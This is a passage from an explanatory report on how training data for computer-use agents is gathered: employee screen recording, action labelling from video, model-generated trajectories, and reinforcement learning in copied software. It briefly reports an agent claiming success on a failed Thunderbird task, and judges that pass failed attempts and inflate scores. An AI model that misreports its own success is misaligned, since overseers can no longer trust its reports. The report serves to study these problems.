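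Employees objected because they worried that the software would capture passwords, credit card details, immigration documents and health information, and feared that they were training their own replacements. In the same week as the first reports, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, 10% of its workforce. The company said that it would not use the data in performance reviews and that it had safeguards for sensitive content. When an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth answered that nobody could do so on a company laptop. He suggested that people with concerns avoid checking personal email on work laptops.

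In a June memo, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). By then, more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the programme, and the number later passed 1,800. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, doubted that Meta would grant every exemption.

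Later that month, a Meta engineer discovered that employees across the company could access the collected data, including private conversations. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 22 June that Meta was pausing the programme. It was still suspended in mid-September, when Business Standard reported that Meta had not cancelled it and would make participation optional if it resumed. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings, so the programme has produced no public evidence so far that recordings of real work make better training data than recordings of set tasks.

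A voluntary version would address one of the employees' main complaints but would probably record a less representative group. Wang and colleagues accept the same limitation in AgentNet, because people who decline after learning about the risks don't appear in the data. At a company, those people may well include employees who handle medical claims, salaries or legal disputes. An agent would then have few examples to learn from of the work where confidentiality matters most.

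## Recovering actions from screen video

Millions of hours of computer work are already online as video. Advocates of learning from video think these recordings contain most of the data that developers lack, because a model can often infer the unrecorded mouse and keyboard actions from what appears on screen.

Sequoia Capital, which invested in the start-up Standard Intelligence, calls training on such video "the only approach that can truly scale action data". Standard Intelligence's *A Brief Fundraising Update* describes computing power, no longer data, as the limit on computer use.

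### Inferring an action from its effect

An inverse dynamics model estimates which action a person took by comparing the screen before and after it. In the simplest version it receives two consecutive frames and gives a probability for each possible action:

p( *a*ₜ | *o*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁ )

A model that receives a whole clip can also use frames from long before or after the action:

p( *a*ₜ | *o*₀, …, *o*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁, …, *o*ₙ )

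An agent's policy can only use frames up to *o*ₜ, because the later ones don't exist yet when it acts. Suppose cell B4 is selected and shows 120. An agent that imitates people must predict whether this person will type a new figure, copy the old one or close the file, which depends on what the person wants. The inverse dynamics model also receives the next frames, in which B4 shows 150, so it only has to infer what action caused the change. For this it needs to learn how a spreadsheet responds to keys and clicks, which is much simpler than learning what people do with spreadsheets.

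Developers use this difference in three stages. They first record some people working, logging all mouse and keyboard input. They then train an inverse dynamics model, or labeller, on these recordings. Finally, they run the labeller over a much larger collection of videos and train the agent on the result. The agent's training is ordinary imitation learning, except that the loss uses the labeller's estimate of each action instead of a recorded action.

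### Minecraft as the first large test

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, applied the three stages to Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. Many videos of the game are online, and players use its menus with a mouse and keyboard. The researchers already had computer use in mind as a later application.

Their best labeller was trained on 1,962 hours of play by paid contractors. On recordings not used in training, it identified 90.6% of key presses correctly and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement. It needed about a hundredth as much data as an imitation model, which supports the claim that labelling is the easier problem. The team then searched the web with terms such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. Removing other versions of the game and clips with overlays, such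 as the player's face, left about 70,000 hours.

A model trained on these videos learned to chop down trees, turn the wood into planks and occasionally build a crafting table. Building a table takes a skilled player about 970 consecutive actions. The model built 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors, but it was a far better starting point for reinforcement learning than an untrained network. After further imitation training on early-game videos, followed by reinforcement learning, the agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of its ten-minute games. An agent that began reinforcement learning untrained earned almost no reward, because it never completed the first steps by chance.

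The labelled recordings were also cheap. In a smaller experiment, Baker and colleagues found that agents did not improve further when the labeller was trained on more than about 100 hours of recordings. They estimated that the necessary recordings cost about $2,000.

Minecraft is a single program with fixed rules, though, while a labeller for computer work has to account for how thousands of programs respond. The Minecraft model also couldn't follow instructions. It continued as a typical player might, and early attempts to steer it with text from the videos' captions had only a weak effect.

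### FDM-1's data and compression

Standard Intelligence extended the method to computer use in general with FDM-1, announced in February 2026. The company trained a labeller on 40,000 hours of labelled recordings from contractors, then used it to label its collection of 11 million hours of video. FDM-1 trained on only a portion of that collection. The announcement does not give the portion's size, so it could have been much less than the well-known 11 million hours.

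There were 275 hours of video for each hour of labelled recordings, compared with about 36 in the Minecraft work. At the roughly $9 an hour that AgentNet's annotators cost, 40,000 hours of labelled recordings would cost $360,000, compared with about $100 million for 11 million hours.

The labeller processes all the frames of a clip together. It first predicts the actions it is most confident about, then uses them to predict the rest. Copying text, for example, often changes nothing on the screen, so the labeller can identify the copy shortcut only once the same text appears somewhere else.

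Most screen agents keep a few screenshots in view. FDM-1 takes in continuous video at 30 frames a second, which would overwhelm an ordinary model. By the company's estimate, one minute fills a million tokens in a typical model that reads images and text, or about 560 tokens per frame. Its own video encoder fits almost two hours into the same million:

2 hours × 3,600 seconds × 30 frames = 216,000 frames

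1,000,000 tokens ÷ 216,000 frames ≈ 4.6 tokens per frame

At that rate, the whole collection contains:

11,000,000 hours × 108,000 frames per hour × 4.6 tokens ≈ 5.5 trillion tokens

A table in the same announcement gives 1 hour and 40 minutes of video per million tokens, which works out at 5.6 tokens per frame and 6.6 trillion tokens in all. Either way, the compression makes the project feasible, since the typical model would need about 660 trillion tokens for the same video. The company expects to collect much more. Standard Intelligence's *How to Rack 30 Petabytes of Storage* describes a cluster that cost under $500,000 to build and has room for 90 million hours.

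FDM-1 then predicts key presses, scrolling and small mouse movements directly from the video, without writing out any reasoning. Working from video suits dragging, drawing and other continuous movements, which are awkward for an agent that acts on one still picture at a time. But FDM-1 did not start from a language model, so it begins without the background knowledge that made general models so useful for operating computers. It has to learn what an invoice is, for example, from the videos and transcripts of the speech in them.

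### What FDM-1's tests cover

Standard Intelligence tested its data on six tasks of its own: typing, remembering words, remembering symbols, hitting targets with the mouse, operating interface elements, and computer-aided design (CAD). Each saved version of the model attempted each task 5,000 times. For symbols, targets and interface elements, training on automatically labelled video gave better results than training on contractor recordings. For typing and remembering words, the model improved more slowly on the automatic labels, which the company attributes to labelling errors.

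This comparison tests the labels themselves, which seem good enough to teach mouse control but less good for teaching keyboard use. It is much weaker evidence of whether FDM-1 can do a job. The company published no score on OSWorld-Verified or any other public benchmark, so nobody can compare the model with agents that use screenshots. The six tasks also don't establish whether it can follow an unfamiliar written instruction or use something it saw an hour earlier, which is the main reason to want two hours of video in context.

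The announcement includes a video of FDM-1 shaping a gear in the 3D program Blender. The demonstration ran on a virtual machine whose state engineers can save and copy, which lets a model make many attempts from the same point. The video shows that the model can produce the sequence of actions, but not how often it succeeds.

Investors still put $75 million into Standard Intelligence, a team of six, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 30 April. The company now expects "superhuman performance on general computer tasks". It also had FDM-1 steer a car, and *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) trains models for robots on desktop recordings, but neither project measures how well a model does computer work.

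### Turning tutorials into trajectories

Other teams keep the language model and adapt the video to it by converting each tutorial into screenshots, actions and written reasons, the same format as a cleaned-up human demonstration.

Researchers find suitable videos by searching online and then filtering the results. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to invent tasks for 69 applications, then searched for videos of those tasks. Gemini then discarded the parts that showed a talking head, a zoomed-in window or a blurred transition. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) began with searches such as "Excel tutorial" and added a whole YouTube channel if at least 80% of its sampled videos were suitable. A small model then detected the mouse pointer and kept only stretches where it was visible most of the time, which reduced 10,000 hours of video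 to 7,377.

Xiong and colleagues worked on a far larger scale in Video2GUI. A text classifier used titles and descriptions to narrow 500 million YouTube videos to about 20 million. A second model then used the first minute of each remaining video to rate its topic, narration and recording quality. The 4.16 million videos that passed total about 300,000 hours.

The teams also recover the actions differently. Song and colleagues had a program browse live websites and record about 600,000 screen changes, along with the action that caused each one, so they could train their labeller without human recordings. Lu and colleagues trained two models on recordings from OpenCUA, one to find when an action happens and one to fill in its details, such as the position of a click. Xiong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro instead of training an inverse dynamics model. It processed up to four minutes of video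 at a time, wrote down the task and each action, and then found the action's exact position in sharper frames from around that moment. This cost about 8 cents a sample.

| Method | Videos processed | Data produced | OSWorld score without the video data | OSWorld score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch and Learn | 53,125 | 53,125 trajectories | 1.9% | 13.0% |
| VideoAgentTrek | 39,000 | 1.52 million steps | 9.3% | 15.8% |
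| Video2GUI | 4.16 million | 12.7 million trajectories | 10.4% | 12.3% |

The first two methods used OSWorld-Verified and the third used OSWorld. The baselines also differ. Watch and Learn's baseline is a general model with no extra training, so some of the gain may come from learning how to format an action. When Watch and Learn started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which was already trained to operate a screen, the gain was 3.8 points. In the other two rows, both models had been trained on existing datasets, so those comparisons are a stricter test of what video adds.

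Video2GUI has by far the most data but the smallest gain, about seven of OSWorld's 369 tasks. Video helped more on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, where the score rose from 23.3% to 31.9%. This may be because the other training data came largely from phones. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a grounding test with professional software, the score rose from 41.2% to 56.9%. The existing datasets alone raised the score to 49.3%, so video accounts for about half of that improvement.

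All these results come from small models of about seven billion parameters, and all the OSWorld scores are far below the 85% that the best agent reached in August 2026. They show that video can help a weak agent, but it is much less certain that video adds anything to a model that already uses software well. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Song and colleagues gave stronger models relevant labelled videos as examples, without further training. Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 43.9% to 45.5%, or about six tasks. OpenAI's o3 rose from 21.8% to 24.3%, but gained nothing when the videos were random. Frames without the recovered actions didn't help either model.

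### Learning from single changes of screen

A model may not need whole tasks to learn from screen data. In *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (July 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues cut existing trajectories into single steps, each with a screenshot, an action and the next screenshot. They removed the instructions and trained a model on two exercises. In one, it inferred the action from the two screenshots. In the other, it drew the second screenshot from the first and the action. For the budget spreadsheet, the second exercise would give the model a screenshot with B4 selected and the action of typing "150", and the model would draw the cell with its new value.

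The model then trained on ordinary trajectories with instructions. On AgentNetBench, which checks single actions against human demonstrations, the extra stage raised its score by 2.3 to 6.2 points, depending on the trajectories. On two phone datasets the gain was below one point. In one trial the single steps came from the same 18,000 trajectories that the model trained on later, so the 2.4-point gain came from the exercises and not from new data.

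Liu and colleagues also found that steps picked at random worked about as well as steps from complete trajectories. This suggests that a video clip could be useful even if nobody knows the person's goal. But all of their steps came with correct actions from recorded logs rather than actions inferred from video. They also did not test whether the model completes more tasks on a live computer.

### Shortcuts and wrong labels

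Some actions in the budget example are hard for labellers to recover. Clicking B4 moves the selection border, and typing makes 150 appear. Pressing Return moves the border down a cell, but so would pressing the down arrow. Ctrl+S may change nothing on screen. If the labeller misses it, an agent trained on the recovered trajectory could learn to edit the budget and stop without saving it.

Lu and colleagues tested their model on 23 hours of recordings with known actions. It found 76% of clicks and 80% of scrolls, but only 8% of key presses other than typed text, including shortcuts. Song and colleagues' labeller can't identify shortcuts at all, because it has only six possible actions: clicking, releasing the button, scrolling, typing, waiting and moving the mouse. Agents that learn from such data may learn to go through menus even when the person in the video used a faster shortcut.

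Labellers also get visible actions wrong. Lu and colleagues' first model found about 70% of the actions in unseen YouTube tutorials, and human checkers judged the details right in 65.8% of a sample of 500. If both rates hold for a typical video, fewer than half of its actions reach the training data correctly labelled. Song and colleagues report 91.7% accuracy on web pages, but many of their videos show desktop programs for design, audio or programming. Xiong and colleagues checked 200 actions and found more than 95% accurate, though such a check can't reveal the actions that Gemini missed.

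The effect of these errors depends on what the model has already learned. Song and colleagues relabelled their own videos with an older method, TongUI, which had scored 72.3% on the same accuracy test. Training on these less accurate labels raised the untrained model from 1.9% to 5.4% but lowered the already trained UI-TARS model from 27.3% to 23.8%. TongUI had used UI-TARS to write the labels, so the training probably reinforced that model's mistakes.

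Lu and colleagues dealt with the problem by training on the noisy video first and on clean human demonstrations afterwards. Xiong and colleagues did much the same, and also tested their model without the second step. It scored 6.0% on AndroidWorld, down from 16.4% before any video training. In these systems, video reduces the number of demonstrations a developer needs but doesn't replace them.

### Goals and the skill of the person on screen

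An agent has to learn which actions carry out which instruction, but a video rarely comes with a precise instruction. Song and colleagues used the video's title as the instruction, while Xiong and colleagues had Gemini write one for each part of a video. Both approaches work best for short lessons with a single purpose, such as how to raise the volume in a media player. A programmer's three-hour stream might begin with one fault, move to another and leave both unsolved. When an agent practises in a test environment, a program can check whether it reached the right result, but nobody checks this for the person in a video.

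Tutorials have one advantage over silent recordings of office work because the teacher often explains each step. For every action, Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the speech from a minute before to a minute after and had it write the reason for the action. If the accountant who moved the invoice had been recording a tutorial, the narration would probably have included the rule about expensive purchases.

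People make software tutorials mainly for beginners, and the filters strengthen this bias. Xiong and colleagues' rating scale gives the highest mark for relevance to videos that explain features "rather than completing entire projects", and they then kept only videos shorter than 12 minutes. The resulting dataset has many examples of inserting a chart but few of an analyst spending an afternoon deciding which chart a report needs. VideoAgentTrek's trajectories are longer, averaging 39 steps, but more than a third of its videos are about the operating system itself. Standard Intelligence's collection might contain more sustained work, since the company mentions film editing and programming streams, but it hasn't published a breakdown.

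### Rights in the videos

A public tutorial isn't necessarily free to copy for training a commercial model. The teacher may hold rights in the recording, and the software company may hold rights in parts of what it shows. A live stream can also expose a stranger's email address. CUA-Suite uses only open-source programs, but Xiong and colleagues crawled YouTube on a huge scale and set out to publish screenshots from other people's videos. They name no specific consequence of the work in their impact statement.

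Publishing images from the videos raises the question of permission more directly than training on them privately, but companies that don't publish their collections face it too. If courts or platforms required permission for each video, developers would have to negotiate with millions of uploaders or use much smaller licensed collections. Video would then lose much of its cost advantage over paying people to record their screens.

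## Having models generate trajectories

A model that can use software, even unreliably, can generate its own trajectories. Developers then don't have to record employees or license videos, and the harness logs every action exactly. Some researchers therefore expect existing models to produce the training data for later ones. But the models make mistakes, so developers put much of their effort into choosing tasks and rejecting bad attempts.

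### From a proposed task to a kept trajectory

Most projects follow the same steps. A model proposes a task, such as changing a budget figure and saving the file. Another model, called the teacher, attempts it in real software. A judge, usually also a model, reads the record of the attempt and decides whether it succeeded. The developers discard the failures and train a new model, the student, to imitate the remaining trajectories, just as they would train it on human demonstrations.

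Failed attempts cost money too, so the price of a usable trajectory depends on how many attempts pass:

cost per kept trajectory = price of one attempt ÷ share of attempts kept

If an attempt costs $0.50, a kept trajectory costs $1 when half of the attempts pass and $10 when 5% pass. Long tasks cost more per kept trajectory because each attempt takes more steps and fewer attempts pass.

### Where the tasks come from

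The simplest approach is to have a model write the tasks first, but it may write tasks that nobody can do or check. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft generated trajectories on live websites. Until the team set stricter rules, up to 29% of the proposed tasks were impossible or uncheckable, such as making a phone call or booking a flight with no destination.

*OS-Genesis*, by Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024), reverses the order. An agent first explores a program, and a model then infers from the recorded actions what task they could have served. If the agent happened to switch on a dark theme, the task becomes "switch on the dark theme". Such a task is certainly possible in that program, but aimless clicking seldom produces a task that anyone would want done. In *EchoTrail-GUI*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2025) therefore let their agent try unfamiliar buttons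 for only a few steps before it had to choose a goal and pursue it. They collected more than 4,000 phone trajectories, which they mainly show to an agent as examples while it works.

*AgentTrek*, by Xu, Lu and colleagues (2024), takes written tutorials from the web and has an agent follow them on the real websites. Each tutorial supplies a task that somebody thought worth explaining and the steps for doing it. This method produced about 10,000 trajectories. It works only for tasks that people have written about, and an old tutorial may describe buttons that no longer exist.

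Fara-7B's training tasks came from three sources. About 28% were based on web pages chosen for a particular skill. For example, a cinema's page for a film might lead to the task "book two tickets". About 67% came from an agent that explored a randomly chosen website and revised its task as it learned what the site could do. These tasks were usually simpler, and successful attempts averaged five or six actions. The remaining training tasks were variations on existing ones.

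### Fara-7B and the price of hard tasks

Two agents worked on each task. One operated the browser, while the other planned, compared the screen before and after each action, and changed the plan when the first kept repeating itself. They stopped at "critical points", such as a payment or an application the user hadn't approved. Three model judges then examined each finished attempt. The first read the actions and the final answer. The second wrote a marking scheme and required 80% of the points. The third compared the answer with the most relevant screenshots to catch made-up details, such as a calorie count that no page had shown.

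This produced 145,603 trajectories with about a million steps on 70,117 websites. The team estimates the cost at roughly $1 per trajectory with GPT-5 as the teacher. The estimate is based on 600 trajectories of about 19 steps each, or about 5 cents a step, so it may not include the cost of failed attempts. The table below applies that rate to several kinds of task, using the team's data on the average length of successful attempts and the share of attempts that the judges passed. The resulting dollar figures are rough.

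| Kind of task | Average actions | Share passed | Cost of an attempt | Cost of a kept trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring random websites | 5.1 | 43% | $0.27 | $0.62 |
| Comparing prices | 32.1 | 33% | $1.69 | $5 |
| Finding a hotel | 28.2 | 13% | $1.48 | $11 |
| Shopping for 3 to 7 items | 50.6 | 21% | $2.66 | $13 |
| Finding a flight | 21.3 | 3% | $1.12 | $37 |

The calculation assumes that a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one. Many attempts ended early because of an error, so the true cost is probably lower, especially for flights. Some of those errors had little to do with the teacher's skill. When the team switched to a commercial service that hosts browser sessions, the pass rate rose from 3% to 11% for flights and from 9% to 35% for buying a single item.

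Even at $1, a synthetic trajectory isn't much cheaper than a simple human one. AgentNet's human trajectories cost about $1.40 each and were about as long as the 600 in Microsoft's estimate. The larger advantage of synthetic trajectories is speed. Using cheaper models, 40 machines completed 600 attempts an hour. At that rate, they could have matched the number of trajectories in AgentNet in about 38 hours, before the judges rejected any attempts, while AgentNet's annotators needed six months.

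Microsoft trained a small open model with seven billion parameters on this data to produce Fara-7B, which completed 73.5% of WebVoyager tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which other developers had trained from the same base model, completed 66.4%. On Online-Mind2Web, a harder set of 300 tasks on popular websites, Fara-7B scored 34.1% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 31.3%. Fara-7B cost about 2.5 cents per WebVoyager task, compared with about 30 cents for agents built on GPT-4o or GPT-5.

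In June 2026, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues reported in *Fara-1.5* that a model with nine billion parameters scored 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web. They had replaced the pair of agents with a single teacher, GPT-5.4, which raised the teacher's success rate on that test from 67% to 83%. They also forbade the teacher some shortcuts, such as writing a complicated web address to skip a site's search form, because a small student would struggle to copy them. The new student also started from a newer base model, so better trajectories account for only part of the improvement.

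### OS-Wizard and specialist software

A teacher model can't demonstrate a program it doesn't know how to use. OS-Wizard (Liu et al., October 2026) addressed this by combining exploration with tutorials. Starting from a program's opening screen, models including GPT-5.6 Sol tried ten different first actions, then up to seven continuations of each, then up to four at the next step. The system saved snapshots of the whole virtual machine at promising points so later attempts could start there without repeating every click. After these three steps, the branching stopped. A model then read relevant tutorials, wrote a task that included the steps already taken, and continued along a single path until GPT-5.6 Sol judged the task complete.

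This method produced 5,739 of the 10,919 trajectories, and separate attempts at single tasks produced most of the others. The remaining 1,486 replay existing mathematical proofs line by line in an editor for the proof language Lean, so no model had to find those proofs. Tutorials matter most in the programs where the teacher model is weakest. Without tutorials, 76% of the paths in KAlgebra (a mathematics program) and GRASS GIS (a mapping program) reached the 16-step limit unfinished.

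The trained 27-billion-parameter model scored 64.1% on ScienceBoard, above the human score of 59.8%. To compare methods, the researchers also trained the same base model on 10,000 steps from each. It scored 36.5% with OS-Wizard's data, 18.9% with data from a method that branches off from existing trajectories, and 13.0% with data from a method modelled on OS-Genesis.

Much of the improvement came from code rather than better clicking. In most ScienceBoard programs, the agent could send commands directly to the software. With 20,000 training steps, the model scored 55.0% when the data included such commands and 26.6% when it didn't. On OSWorld, where it could use only the screen, training on the full dataset raised its score from 39.1% to 42.9%. The six specialist programs in the training data are also the six in ScienceBoard, so the ScienceBoard result shows skill at new tasks in familiar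 programs, but not whether the model could learn to use an unfamiliar one.

### Screens drawn by an image generator

OS-Wizard still had to install and run each program. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *AutoGUIWorld* by having an image generator, gpt-image-2, draw the screens. They call the generator a visual world model because it predicts what a screen will look like after an action.

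The process starts with a description of an imaginary computer, including its operating system, visual style and open windows. An image generator draws the first screenshot from this description, and a model writes a task that suits what is visible. A planner then lists all the actions in advance, along with the change each should cause. For each action, another model looks at the current screenshot and writes an editing instruction, which the generator applies. A separate model finds the coordinates of each element the agent is supposed to click.

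For the budget task, the generator would have to draw a new total as well as the new figure in B4. A real spreadsheet calculates the total, but an image generator can easily draw a total that looks right but is wrong.

The method produced 79,266 single steps on imaginary Ubuntu, Windows and macOS desktops and in Chrome. Yang and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on them and tested it in real software:

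| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 33.0% | 40.8% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 19.4% | 27.9% |
| macOSWorld | 28.1% | 45.0% |
| ScienceBoard, without the Lean tasks | 14.0% | 32.2% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (grounding) | 31.7% | 57.1% |

These gains are large, and they are good evidence that a model can learn real skills from an imagined interface. Chrome tasks were the exception. The model's score on them fell from 39.0% to 26.0% on OSWorld and from 11.2% to zero on Windows Agent Arena, even though 44% of the training steps were set in Chrome.

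Yang and colleagues also trained the same base model on about 350,000 steps from AgentNet's human demonstrations. The resulting model's best scores on the four interactive tests were all lower, including 16.8% on ScienceBoard. The comparison is loose because only the AgentNet model reasoned before acting. Still, the model trained on imagined data did at least as well with less than a quarter as many steps.

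Gemini checked 42,526 desktop steps and found that 3.04% led to a screen that didn't fit the action. Among steps with a sensible action and a correctly marked target, the rate was 0.67% for clicks, 6.35% for typing and 7.58% for dragging. Sometimes the generator drew a different terminal command from the one in the plan, or a finished, formatted flyer when the agent had only typed the text. The researchers removed the steps that Gemini flagged. However, the screen at the end of a bad step is also the start of the next one, so some remaining steps may begin from a screen that the earlier actions could not have produced.

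The generated trajectories also almost always succeed, because the planner chooses the actions before the first one happens. They therefore contain few examples of an agent recovering from its own mistakes.

A working copy of a program avoids invented totals, but somebody has to build it. For Fara-1.5, a coding agent built copies of websites from recordings of people using them, usually with three to five rounds of human corrections. Training on copies of four websites raised a model's success rate on the real ones from 73.4% to 83.4%. Copies also let an agent practise sending an email or completing a purchase, which would be risky on a live site.

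### Whether a student can outperform its teacher

The Fara-1.5 results are consistent with the idea that a student model cannot outperform the teacher it imitates. The teacher scored 83.4% on Online-Mind2Web, and the largest student scored 72.3%. Awadallah and colleagues call the teacher's score an approximate upper bound for this kind of training.

Filtering out a teacher's failed attempts can raise the limit on the student's performance. Suppose the teacher completes a task in 40% of its attempts. In five independent attempts, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A student that faithfully copied only the successes could become more reliable than the teacher. But a task that the teacher never completes adds nothing to the training data.

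OS-Wizard's students outperformed their strongest teacher, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ScienceBoard. The teacher scored 42.6%, and a student with only eight billion parameters scored 46.6%. That lead is about seven of the 169 tasks, and the small student did worse than the teacher in the mapping program. The larger student beat the teacher much more clearly, scoring 64.1% overall and higher in all six subject areas. While collecting data, the teacher had tutorials, saved starting points and a check on its work, but it had none of these during the test. The student could therefore learn things that the teacher didn't know on its own. The people in the PC Agent-E experiment gave Claude similar help by supplying sensible screens to start from.

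These results are good news for anyone who wants a small, cheap agent. They are weaker evidence that frontier models can generate the data to train better successors, because the students are small open models and most of their teachers are much more capable in general. None of the experiments tests whether the strongest available model improves when it trains on its own filtered attempts. Microsoft's teacher improved because OpenAI had released a better model.

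### Failed attempts that pass the judge

If a judge accepts a failed attempt, the student learns to fail in the same way. In EchoTrail-GUI, Li and colleagues kept only trajectories that a critic model rated at least four out of five. They found that giving an agent poor examples was worse than giving it none.

The Fara-7B team compared its judges with people, and the two agreed 83.3% of the time. The false positive rate was 16.7% and the false negative rate 18.4%. If these are the share of failed attempts that pass and the share of successful ones that don't, the harm depends on how often the teacher succeeds. With *p* for the teacher's true success rate, the share of kept trajectories that are really failures is:

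0.167(1 − *p*) ÷ [0.167(1 − *p*) + 0.816*p*]

This comes to 5% if the teacher succeeds 80% of the time, 17% if it succeeds half the time and 45% if it succeeds 20% of the time. The same judge can therefore be good enough for easy tasks and nearly useless for hard ones, where developers need data most. The calculation also optimistically assumes that attempts at hard tasks are no harder to judge.

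Lenient judges can also make the trained student model look better than it is. On WebVoyager, GPT-4o scored Fara-7B at 73.5%, but human graders hired by the browser company Browserbase scored it at 62%.

Evidence from inside the software makes it possible to judge more reliably whether an attempt succeeded. For tasks that change something in a copy of a website, the Fara-1.5 pipeline compares the database before and after the attempt, so a model only has to decide whether the changed rows are the intended ones. In OS-Wizard, a Lean proof counted as finished only if it compiled. Live websites rarely allow such checks, because agent developers can't read the sites' databases.

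### Short and shallow tasks

Tasks that models invent also tend to be simple. While designing OSWorld 2.0, XLANG Lab asked a language model for task ideas. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that the proposals had unrealistic input files and combined barely related operations. Many could also be gamed, because the model hadn't considered other valid solutions. The team used the proposals only for inspiration, and trained annotators produced about 90% of the final tasks. A benchmark needs better tasks than a training set does, since a model can still learn to click correctly from an odd task. But a student trained mainly on unrelated operations gets little experience of work in which one step depends on another.

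The trajectories are short as well. Fara-7B's average 6.9 steps, and half of OS-Wizard's have four steps or fewer, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task in OSWorld 2.0. Filtering out failed attempts skews the data further toward short trajectories, because long attempts fail more often. A developer who wants long trajectories has to ask for them specifically and pay the higher prices in the table above.

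A student model may not need many trajectories to learn a narrow skill. Fara-7B's training data included fewer than 4,000 trajectories each for flights and hotels, yet on new tasks of both kinds it came within three points of an agent built on OpenAI's much larger o3. Those trajectories averaged 20 to 30 actions and stopped before the purchase, so we can infer little from them about how many examples a student would need to learn a job that takes a person an hour or more.

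## Reinforcement learning in copies of real software

A model can also learn from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. Supporters of this method think agents need places to practise and a reliable way to check whether they succeeded more than they need recordings.

The team behind OpenAI's ChatGPT agent takes this view. According to The Decoder, team member Edward Sun said a model can reliably improve at a task "as long as you can grade the task". The team doesn't tell the agent which tool to use. Sun's colleague Casey Chu said they "lock it in a room, and it experiments".

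### Instruction, starting state and verifier

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, define a practice task as an instruction, a starting state that engineers can restore, and a reward function that gives the final state a score from 0 to 1. The reward function is a verifier, a program or model that decides whether the agent did the task correctly. For the budget spreadsheet, the starting state could be a virtual machine with the file open and 120 in cell B4. The verifier could be a few lines of Python:

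```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

def verify(path):
    sheet = load_workbook(path).active
    return 1.0 if sheet["B4"].value == 150 else 0.0
```

A mathematics problem needs only a question and a checkable answer, but a computer-use task has several parts that must work together. If a file is missing, the task is impossible, and if the verifier opens the wrong file, the task is useless. Wang and colleagues estimate that an expert needs hours to write one such task by hand.

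### One round of practice

The training software starts several identical machines, and the current model attempts the same task on each. The model's choices are partly random, so the attempts differ. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each attempt's score with the scores of the others. If *r* is an attempt's score, μ the group's average and σ its standard deviation, the attempt's advantage is:

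*A* = (*r* − μ) ÷ σ

Suppose that three of eight attempts at the budget task succeed and five fail, perhaps because the agent didn't save the file. The average score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 = +1.29, and each failure gets (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 = −0.77. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. A limit on how much the probabilities can change in one update prevents eight attempts from changing the model too much.

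If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 8 | 0 | None |

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes a real group of eight attempts at a task in which the agent had to switch the email program Thunderbird to its Tags view, hide the "Get Messages" button and close the program. Two attempts began with the same five actions, but one then hid the whole header containing the button, while the other hid only the button. The agent reported success both times, but the verifier read the saved settings and gave the first attempt 0 and the second 1. Five of the eight attempts succeeded, so the formula above gives these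 two attempts advantages of −1.29 and +0.77.

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so training encourages an action that all eight attempts share about as much as it discourages it. Most of the learning comes from the actions that differ between attempts. But every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an agent makes 49 sensible clicks and then one fatal mistake, training discourages all 50 actions, and it takes many more attempts to reveal which one was wrong.

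### How engineers build the copies

Desktop programs can run in virtual machines, which engineers save in a chosen state and restore after each attempt. Live websites are less suitable for practice because they require logins and limit how often a visitor can load pages, and an outsider can't reset them. Wang and colleagues therefore had coding agents build 94 imitation web applications. One agent researched the real product and wrote a specification, another wrote the application, and a third tried every button and reported faults until the copy matched the specification. Engineers can load different data into the same copy, so an email application can start with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for another.

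Coding agents wrote the tasks too. If the same agent prepares the correct result and writes the verifier, the verifier tends to check for that agent's own procedure, so Wang and colleagues split the work between two agents. The first prepared two machines, one in the starting state and one with the task done. The second, which couldn't read the first one's scripts, wrote a verifier that had to tell the two machines apart. The team then used trial attempts and votes by several models to remove ambiguous or impossible tasks, which left 32,112 tasks in the 94 web applications and 16 desktop programs.

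The NorthCUA team also tests its verifiers on deliberately wrong results, such as a record that was updated correctly when the requested file was never exported. *Qwen-CUA* describes dividing longer tasks into phases, each starting from the checked end state of the previous one. Some of its tasks leave out necessary information, which a simulated user provides only if the agent asks.

A script can check the value of a spreadsheet cell, but it can't judge whether a presentation is persuasive. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) notes that real desktop software rarely provides a reliable signal that a task is complete. Developers can use a model as the judge instead, but the agent is then also trained on the judge's mistakes.

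### The market for environments

AI companies build some of these environments themselves and buy others from start-ups. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a website copy typically costs about $20,000, and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds for ChatGPT agent. At that price, two hundred copies would cost $4 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models.

Barber and Denain gathered more prices from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies, in an article from early 2026:

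| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
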